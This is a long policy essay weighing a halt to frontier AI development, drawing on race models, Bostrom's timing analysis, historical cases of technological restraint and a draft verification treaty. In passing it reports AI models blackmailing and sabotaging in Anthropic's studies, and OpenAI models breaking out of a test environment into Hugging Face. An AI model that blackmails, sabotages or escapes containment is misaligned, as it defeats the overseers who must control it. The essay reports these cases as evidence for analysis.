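The games have only two players, who choose once and simultaneously. Real developers train a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and most of them useful, and nobody knows which step would be fatal. Repetition can make restraint easier, since each side can respond to a breach by resuming development, but it can also make restraint harder, because no single step looks dangerous enough to stop for. The games also assume that p is the same whether one player builds or both do, so they leave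 out the possibility that racing makes developers careless.

### A rival who races anyway

Grace built a richer model in a spreadsheet, in which players can trade speed for safety. One of her examples sounds like a clear case for racing. With Alice and Bob as the players, its assumptions are:

- Alice and Bob each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more Alice puts into capabilities compared with Bob, the likelier she is to build AGI first.
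- Bob puts everything into capabilities. If Alice does the same, she has a 50% chance of being first. If she puts everything into safety, she has none.
- Alice's safety work also makes Bob's AGI safer, but only half as much as it would make her own.
- Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom. It has a further 7% chance of "lock-in", in which somebody uses it to fix mediocre values in control of the future.
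- If there is a lock-in, Alice always picks a future worth 5% as much as utopia. Bob has a 5% chance of picking one that is actively bad, worth −5%.
- With aligned AGI, Alice always reaches utopia, while Bob has a 5% chance of a mediocre, bad future.

Alice still does best by putting everything into safety. In a rough calculation, utopia is worth 1 and extinction 0, unaligned AGI leads to utopia in the remaining 86% of cases, and "halfway to full safety" means an even chance that the AGI is aligned. If Alice races, she has an even chance of winning, but the winner's AGI is unsafe and the expected value is about 0.863, hardly higher if she wins than if Bob does. If she works only on safety, Bob is certain to win, but his AGI is halfway to safe and the expected value rises to about 0.905.

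That last point matters more than the 7%. If Alice values a future Bob controls at less than about 91% of the same future under her control, all-out racing beats all-out safety in the same calculation. Grace doubts that foreign values would be so much worse, because she thinks any group with vast intelligence at its disposal would have a similar chance of making something good. The friends she argued with replied that a rival might be more foolish and permanently fix badly chosen values. They also doubted that a rival would use anyone else's safety research. If Bob uses none of Alice's, the two strategies do almost equally well.

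Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether going faster helps. The example establishes that, but it can't show that any real company should stop, because nobody has measured how much one developer's safety work protects people from another's AI. Companies that use the "less careful rival" argument have the same problem, and they seldom give any numbers.

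### More teams and more information

In the richer model, Bob never reacts to Alice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets every team choose its level of safety in response to the others. It models a race to the bottom, in which each team drops a few precautions because the others might.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

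Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a small amount of safety ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than watching someone else win, is worth e × s. Against that, the team runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at total safety, if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest, and their formulas give these chances of disaster:

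| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the chance of disaster, as does a higher μ, which makes skill count for more in the race and carelessness for less. With two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, raising μ from 1 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 23%. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team and only weak teams take risks.

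The surprising result is that knowing rivals' progress increases the danger, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Taken at face value, this counts against publishing test scores that let companies see exactly how far ahead they are. But an agreement to stop also depends on information, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors could meet both needs by confirming that no large training run is under way without telling anyone how capable each company's best model is.

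In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if one of five hostile teams with no information about capabilities stops, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%, because the remaining teams feel less pressure. This contradicts the objection that a careful company that stops hands the lead to less careful rivals, but only because the model gives all the teams the same enmity and the same dislike of disaster. The objection assumes that some teams are more careful by temperament than others. The model is better evidence for a more modest claim, that a careful company which stays in the race may have to give up part of the care that was its reason for staying.

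### What extra time could buy

If stopping alone or together is sometimes sensible, the next question is what anyone gains from the delay. Yudkowsky has argued that if the leading labs backed off, some other company would build the dangerous system perhaps a year later. Grace thinks that even a year or two could be worth a lot, for four reasons:

- Safety research and policy work go on during the delay, along with everything else people might do to help. A year is eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of it has to go into something useful.
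- Relations between states change often, so an agreement that is out of reach this year may be possible later.
- Public opinion can move fast, as it did in February 2020. One year of delay might win several more.
- Other things happen. If doom is what you expect today, doom after a few years of random events is somewhat better.

The point about research is the strongest of these because it rests on a mechanism that is partly measurable. Changes in politics and opinion can make things better or worse. Random events help only if the situation is already so bad that change is more likely to improve it than worsen it, and someone who puts the risk at 5% has no reason to believe that.

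In an exchange about *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht, a critic of pauses, thinks a pause is closer to a biased random draw of a new situation than to the time for improvement that supporters describe, because the financial and corporate structure of today's AI industry might not survive it. Quite different people could then build AI afterwards. How much that should worry anyone depends on their opinion of the companies now in the lead.

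Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that alignment researchers would not use a pause well. She says nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers need to test their ideas on real models, and a pause would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and she considers the theory they produced mostly useless or misleading.

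Later work partly supports Belrose's argument against a pause. Researchers confined to GPT-4 would have learned much less about the blackmail and sabotage that Anthropic studied in its Claude models. But Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, and if she was right, there was little left to study. If a pause began today, researchers would have far more capable models to work on, with plenty of known faults, and AI systems that can run some alignment experiments themselves. Her argument is therefore weaker against a pause now than it was in 2023, though it would be strong again if the faults that matter most appear only in models more capable than today's.

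### Compute overhang

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the problem of compute overhang in reply to Grace, as a reason why slowing down could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. In Belrose's and Shah's accounts the overhang builds up like this:

1. Governments forbid the training of larger models but let chip companies go on improving their products, because people also use the chips for games, science and much else.
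2. The same money buys more computing power every year. Between 2006 and 2021 the amount that a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years.
3. Existing models improve without new training, because cheap computing lets them try out many ideas and check their own work.
4. Researchers find more efficient methods of training by experimenting on smaller models.
5. The pause ends, and companies apply the better chips and the better methods all at once.
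6. Capabilities jump. Developers have little time to find the faults in one generation of models before the next arrives, and a single company may get far ahead.

After t years, the hardware part of the overhang is a factor of 2^(t/2.5). The factor is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty, as Belrose says, but only 4 after five years and about 1.15 after six months. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would therefore have produced very little overhang from chip prices, though a pause that lasts until somebody solves alignment could produce a great deal.

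Even if a pause creates an overhang, it need not make any dangerous system arrive sooner, because without the pause companies would have had chips at least as good on the same date and would have been using them all along. But the pause does remove the series of intermediate models from which developers, regulators and everyone else would have learned. It is worth having if people learn more from several extra years with the old models than they lose by getting the new ones in quick succession.

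The jump may also be smaller than the chip trend implies, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to invest in chips. Governments could also lift the limit in stages. If they let the largest permitted training run double every six months, companies would need two and a half years to work through a sixteenfold backlog, allowing for the chips that improve in the meantime. Belrose replies that even then the legal limit on hardware would rise faster than it would have without a pause, and that real governments are unlikely to manage a careful schedule. She is probably right about that if the pause ends in a political fight. Including chips in the halt would prevent much of the problem but require much more enforcement.

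Shah also worried that a public campaign might lead to restrictions on the wrong companies. The restrictions might cover firms that openly say they are building AGI, most of which have safety teams, but miss firms that dismiss the danger and say they only make tools. A compute threshold mostly avoids this problem because it applies to a training run whatever the company calls the result.

Belrose also predicts that if only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories abroad, illegal projects would rent computing power there, and other governments would try to leap ahead. An agreement that included every major developer would address most of these problems, but she thinks one is unlikely, and fears that the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. States already control nuclear material and ban chemical weapons without such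 an authority. Whether they could also control AI without one depends on how long dangerous training needs large, visible data centres.

### The cost of a year's delay

A halt also postpones whatever good advanced AI would do. Nobody can predict all of that good, but the number of deaths AI could prevent has an upper limit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year. If a well-aligned superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it started work, a year's delay would result in the deaths of just under 0.8% of the 8 billion people alive.

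If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a year's delay repays this cost when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.2%. How demanding that is depends on the starting point:

| Chance of catastrophe now | Share of it that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 78% |
| Below 0.8% | No year's delay can repay its cost |

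The actual death toll from a halt is almost certainly lower. New treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world, and no treatment prevents every accident. Existing AI systems could still help with medicine during a halt, and Grace suspects they could do a lot for longevity if companies focused on it. But 0.8% is a limit on deaths only. It leaves out illness and poverty that AI might relieve, and wars or pandemics that it might prevent.

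The overhang and lost-benefits objections to a pause also partly cancel out, so an opponent can't count both in full. A dangerous jump happens only if companies catch up quickly after the pause, and in that case the benefits arrive nearly on time.

People who put the risk at 5% would need to believe that a year of safety work cuts it by about a sixth. That isn't absurd if the whole industry spends the year on safety, but there is no good evidence for it. Results such as Anthropic's reductions in blackmail by its models are measured in test scores, and no one knows how to convert these into percentage points of catastrophic risk.

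### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper works through the same trade-off in more detail. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient who will die without it. His simplest model sets 40 more years of life, roughly the present average, against 1,400 years, which is what people could expect if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

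(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so for any x below about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, launching at once would beat never launching for any risk below a third.

The 97% figure comes from comparing "now" with "never", a choice that few people propose. It also assumes that only the total number of years lived matters. One critic observed that the same formula would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that trade, which suggests that they don't want such decisions to maximise expected years of life.

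Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Some of his results, by the initial risk:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
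| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The best wait is longest when the risk is high and progress in reducing it is slow but real. Very fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary, but if progress is very slow, people die during a wait that barely lowers the risk. Small changes in what people value also affect how long it is best to wait. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best wait from nothing to 29 years.

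The short delays in the table are largely due to one simplification. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. In reality, just under 0.8% of people die each year, because most are far from old age. His model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three. With the real death rate in the same formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate of the people alive today will rise as they age, but the correct answer is certainly several years. For a 5% risk that falls at the same rate, launching at once is still best.

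Bostrom says he counts only people alive now. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Each year of delay in settling the universe means that an enormous number of possible people never live. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If only people alive now count, the same reduction is worth a delay of a little over one year.

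People therefore disagree about delay partly because they disagree about how much future generations count. Almost everyone's view falls between ignoring future generations completely and letting everyone now alive die for a slightly better chance of a populated galaxy. A person who gives even modest weight to humanity's survival will accept a much longer halt than the 2026 model allows, provided the halt makes AI safer. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy on its own, partly because nobody controls the date.

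The people with the most control over when AGI is deployed may be the wrong ones to decide. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. When such actors decide, better safety methods can backfire. For example, a company willing to launch at any risk below 10% would hold back a system with a risk of 20%, but would launch it if a new technique cut the risk to just under 10%.

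### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the years before AGI is technically possible from a pause between that point and its wide release. During the pause, researchers can study AGI itself, whereas earlier they can only work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He assumes that research during the pause advances very fast for some weeks or months, well for about another year, and then more slowly as the easier problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then delay its wide release by a few months to a few years. Grace had listed a similar argument among the reasons why speed might be safer: if people can slow development only by a limited amount, they may do better to save the slowdown for the end.

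He also lets developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, using a test that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Under the best plan, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This favours pauses that end when a condition is met over pauses that end after a set time, but only if the people in charge would keep waiting after a bad result.

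Much of this depends on the burst of fast progress, which Bostrom assumes but does not measure. It also requires researchers to notice that they have reached AGI and to contain the system while they study it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and they were presumably easier to contain than an AGI would be.

Racing would also make a late pause difficult. A company that paused with AGI ready to release would be giving up the largest prize it had ever had within reach, knowing that rivals were close behind. Armstrong and colleagues expect leaders to cut precautions in that situation. A late pause would need inspections, penalties and some experience of stopping before anyone reached that point. The AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for much the same preparation. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions could therefore still have good reason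 to support a project that works on a halt now.

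## Technologies that were slowed or abandoned in the past

Some people reject a halt without looking at any model of an AI race, because they think someone will always build a profitable technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, argued this in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). He points out that the Ottoman Empire held out against the printing press until 1727 and Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in.

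Grace thinks that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most observers assume. She lists about ten valuable technologies, including fracking, geoengineering and recreational drugs, that have been drastically slowed by worries about safety or ethics. Some of that caution led to deaths. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed a mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

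*Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) has a longer list. It includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and a 250-year ban on firearms under the shoguns whose isolation Suleyman counts as a failure. Maas and Suleyman can both be right. A ban meant to last forever has failed if it ends after 250 years, but few people who want an AI pause are asking for one nearly that long.

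### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer. They had planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist raised concerns. A year later, new methods let biologists combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on the experiments that worried it most. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone observed the moratorium.

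The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under graded safety precautions, with a few experiments still off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made the precautions a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

The scientists who stopped recombinant DNA research were the ones who wanted to do it. Their motives were mixed. According to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), they feared outside regulation, and by treating the danger as a technical problem they kept the decision for themselves. They left military uses and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Stopping the research did little harm, and Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, even argues that the local rules that followed around Boston made the modern biotechnology industry possible there.

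Supporters of AI regulation like this story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Berg's statement that in 33 years none of the experiments had been a hazard to public health. That is weak evidence for the precautions, because the feared dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent. Grace doubts that the precautions would have done much against a severe danger. The *E. coli* that scientists bred to die outside the laboratory was hardier than they believed. She also imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance. They would halve the problem if the organism gave people a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it destroyed civilisation.

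Asilomar is a better precedent for the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter than for a long ban, since Berg's committee mainly asked colleagues to wait for a meeting. But no leading AI company paused. The biologists were a small group who depended on public grants and expected to restart soon, while the AI companies had investors and rivals.

### Human cloning and embryo editing

Researchers announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human since. Later, CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points, made it practical to edit human embryos, and scientists called for a ban on changes that children would inherit. *Trust in Science* compares this with the 1974 call to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. In both cases, informal talks among colleagues led to a published appeal and then a larger conference.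 Their appeal did not stop the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Grace finds this case notable because countries hold back from human genetic engineering without an explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. But that advantage would take about twenty years to arrive, because an edited child has to grow up. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can use embryo screening instead. Governments and patients therefore lose little by waiting, whereas a company can start earning money from a new AI model within weeks.

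A norm among scientists can also weaken suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, examines geoengineering in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might bring the world benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, at a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year. Most climate scientists opposed even research on it, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Large outdoor experiments have remained rare.

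### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the mid-1990s, seed companies had good reason to expect genetically modified (GM) crops to succeed in Europe. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023) describes how Europeans turned against GM food instead. The first GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, just as the mad cow disease crisis broke, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced eleven months later. Neither event involved GM food, but press coverage of it turned hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

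Several governments banned genetically modified (GM) crops that the European Union had approved. Campaigners persuaded the major supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and activists destroyed crops in trial fields. The number of field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which amounted to a European moratorium.

Europe's moratorium on GM crops lasted only a few years, but European farmers still grew only about 0.1 million hectares of them in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Consumers lost little, since GM food was only slightly cheaper. Europe could abstain while American farmers continued, because a country that grows GM maize can't use it to dominate one that doesn't.

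Harrison then asked whether protests could win a similar pause for AI in the United States. He based the comparison on 70 to 80 hours of research into the GM literature, about ten hours on social movements and a survey of six historians. Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, saw several reasons for optimism. The public was already worried about AI, small protests had drawn wide coverage, and biotechnology firms had probably spent more on lobbying than the AI companies. But AI campaigners lacked the allies in government that GM's opponents had, particularly in the Green parties. Harrison thought this outweighed the encouraging signs and concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run.

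Both sides have become stronger since then. Campaigners now have Sanders, Casar and their bill, but the AI companies are far richer than they were in 2023, when Harrison put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion.

### Nuclear power

France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011. American opponents never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger. Of the American reactors begun after 1978, the only ones completed were begun in 2013 or later.

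Heninger estimates that generating a fifth of American electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year. The estimate of lives saved is probably too high for modern American coal plants, which filter their smoke better than older ones did. But replacing natural gas would still save about 2,000 lives a year.

Angela Merkel's government decided to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, for which Japan has confirmed one death from radiation. Shutting half of Germany's plants cost about $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion. Germany went ahead anyway and closed its last plants in 2023. This is strong evidence that economic interests don't always decide whether a technology is kept, but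 it also suggests that public alarm is a poor guide to which technologies to stop.

AI Impacts cautions that, in the cases it studied, nobody may have been able to capture most of the technology's economic value. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. AI companies can charge for most of what their models do, so they have more reason to resist a halt.

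American restraint may also have slowed nuclear research elsewhere. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger observes that countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. Engineers learn to build a technology better and more cheaply by building more of it, so limits on its use also slow its development. Such limits might slow AI less, because a company can make a model more capable without releasing it.

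Decades of restraint can also end when demand returns. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, which advocates against new plants, attributes the industry's current revival almost entirely to AI companies' need for power.

### Two treaties and three failures

The treaties on CFCs and blinding lasers, which PauseAI cites as precedents, both succeeded under favourable conditions. A few large chemical companies made CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Environmental groups publicised the warning, and the United States banned most CFC sprays later that decade. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, two years later. DuPont, a leading producer, came to support it because the company expected to sell the substitutes.

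The United States expected cutting CFCs to cost $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.5 trillion, largely from fewer skin cancers. It would have gained from the cuts even if it had acted alone, which is the reverse of an arms race. Some producers still cheated. After 2012, scientists measured rising emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

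In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. Armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers to aim weapons and measure distances.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, took their case to the same UN forum. States began discussing the weapons there in 2014 but had not agreed on a ban by the end of 2025. The forum works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty, and several expect a large advantage from these weapons. The consensus rule did not prevent the laser ban, so the greater military value of autonomous weapons probably explains more of the lack of agreement than the rule does. Inspectors would also struggle to tell from a drone's exterior whether its software waits for human approval.

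The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed because it favored the United States. The United States would have given up its bombs only once international controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the lesson that rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. A halt to frontier AI now would preserve an American lead, so China would probably want something in return.

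States agreed to ban biological weapons in a convention that took effect a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined the convention, which had no inspectors to detect violations, and went on to run a huge secret weapons programme.

### How frontier AI compares

Several conditions seem to make restraint easier. These scores are rough judgements:

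| | Visible harm | Little military value | Substitutes | Few producers | Easy detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Embryo editing | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GM crops in Europe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
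| Autonomous weapons | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Frontier AI | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Visible harm evidently helps efforts to slow or stop a technology, but it isn't necessary. All the long-lasting successes involved a technology that people could replace, and none required a major power to give up something it considered vital to its defence. Frontier AI's military value makes it harder to stop. Existing models could replace it for many purposes, but not for a government or company that wants to be ahead.

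AI does best on the number of producers. Detection is harder to judge. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) would track advanced chips and put large clusters of them in monitored data centres, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that better algorithms could sharply cut the computing power needed, so it would also restrict some research.

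Maas adds that some abandoned technologies needed long development with no profitable product along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each model they build. Heninger argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping the spread of one that exists, because other countries can copy a working design. That supports the campaigners' case for acting before anyone has built superintelligence.

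### Choosing cases after the fact

These cases cannot show how often attempts to restrain a technology succeed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching written work for technologies that someone had reason to pursue and didn't, so its collection leaves out failed attempts at restraint. Twenty successes could come from 40 serious attempts, a success rate of 50%, or from 2,000, a rate of 1%.

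Maas nevertheless thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is, because an unbuilt technology leaves few traces and observers tend to assume it would never have worked. That is plausible, but the total is still missing. The table has a similar weakness. With so few cases, and with conditions chosen after the outcomes were known, some pattern would probably appear by chance. A better test would list campaigns when they began and follow all of them, including those later forgotten.

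It is also hard to measure how much protest contributed to the successes. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison estimated that protest raised the chance of the European GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. The smaller case studies rest on a few hours' research each. Harrison at first subtracted the chance of success without protest from 100%, but a reader objected that an event wasn't certain to happen just because it did. If protest had raised the chance from 60% to 70%, that method would have credited it with 40 points instead of 10. Harrison now compares the chances with and without protest, but nobody can observe either.

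Germany's reactors and Europe's GM crops show that a valuable technology can be stopped, but they are a poor guide to the chance of stopping AI. One reader of Heninger's essay objected that historical analogy can't account for unprecedented change. Governments might fight harder to keep AI than they ever did for a crop or a power station, or they might fear it more than any earlier technology. For estimates of how much a project would raise the chance of a halt, these cases rule out only the answer that it wouldn't raise it at all because a halt is impossible.

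## Designs for a halt that could be checked and ended

An AI treaty without inspectors would be as easy to break in secret as the ban on biological weapons was. Campaigners who persuade a minister therefore need a workable plan to offer, and a few researchers have begun to write such plans. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four members of MIRI's technical governance team. It contains a full draft treaty in fifteen articles, with the reasons for each.

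### A treaty led by two rivals

The draft puts the United States and China in charge, since no limit would hold without them. They would form an executive council, which other states might join later, and a technical body would do the daily work. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines much as the Sanders–Casar bill does, by the ability to destroy humanity. Nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce such a system. The draft therefore sets low limits on compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations):

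- Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Some models were already over this line in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers have to open their code and data to the technical body, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, anyone can train without permission.
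- Further training of models that existed before the agreement stops at 10^23. Many of these are public, so nobody can take them back, but governments can prevent large changes to them.

People could go on using existing models, and the technical body could exempt safe applications such as self-driving cars.

To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. They would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while small clusters might have to move into bigger ones. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because in the MIRI team's own timetable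 governments register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

The draft would also ban research into better general training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and faster AI chips. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing such research. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of who employs them and place auditors in some organisations. The MIRI team estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to follow. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new idea could come from any of them.

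A country that suspects another of cheating would get an explanation within five days. If still unsatisfied, it could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Penalties would range from closer monitoring to sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of anyone trying to build superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines during that time.

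The inspection procedure has a serious flaw because the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the MIRI team modelled this article, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The team expects the two powers to rely on their intelligence services as well, but satellites can't show what a chip is computing. A later draft could copy the chemical weapons rule, though either government might then refuse to sign.

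### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the main ways one government can check another's claims. Physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so the drawback of verification is largely a loss of secrecy.

| Method | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to show that none go missing | Needs regular access, and covers only the chips they know about |
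| Location signals | A chip answers servers around the world, and the delays show roughly where it is | An owner who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the location |
| Compute accounting | The data centre logs all its work, and inspectors rerun a sample to test the log | Both governments have to trust the computers that do the rerun |
| Slow connections | Chips can send out text for users but not the much larger flows of data that training requires | New methods may let distant chips train together with less data |
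| Sealed processors | A secure processor beside the chip records or restricts its work, and can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it | Needs up to two years of design and testing first |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Governments can frighten witnesses |

Slow connections look especially promising because they need only small changes to existing equipment and don't require inspectors to see the code. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. It could then answer users' questions but would be nearly useless in a large training run.

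Most of the methods need years of research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. Even so, Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements soon if they accepted intrusive inspections. Much of the remaining work is engineering that a small project could start now, without waiting for a government to support a halt.

### Better algorithms and hidden chips

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. On that trend, a training run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. To hold capabilities at the level the limit allows today, governments would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by then. That is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring, and 16 H100s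 could complete a run of that size in three days.

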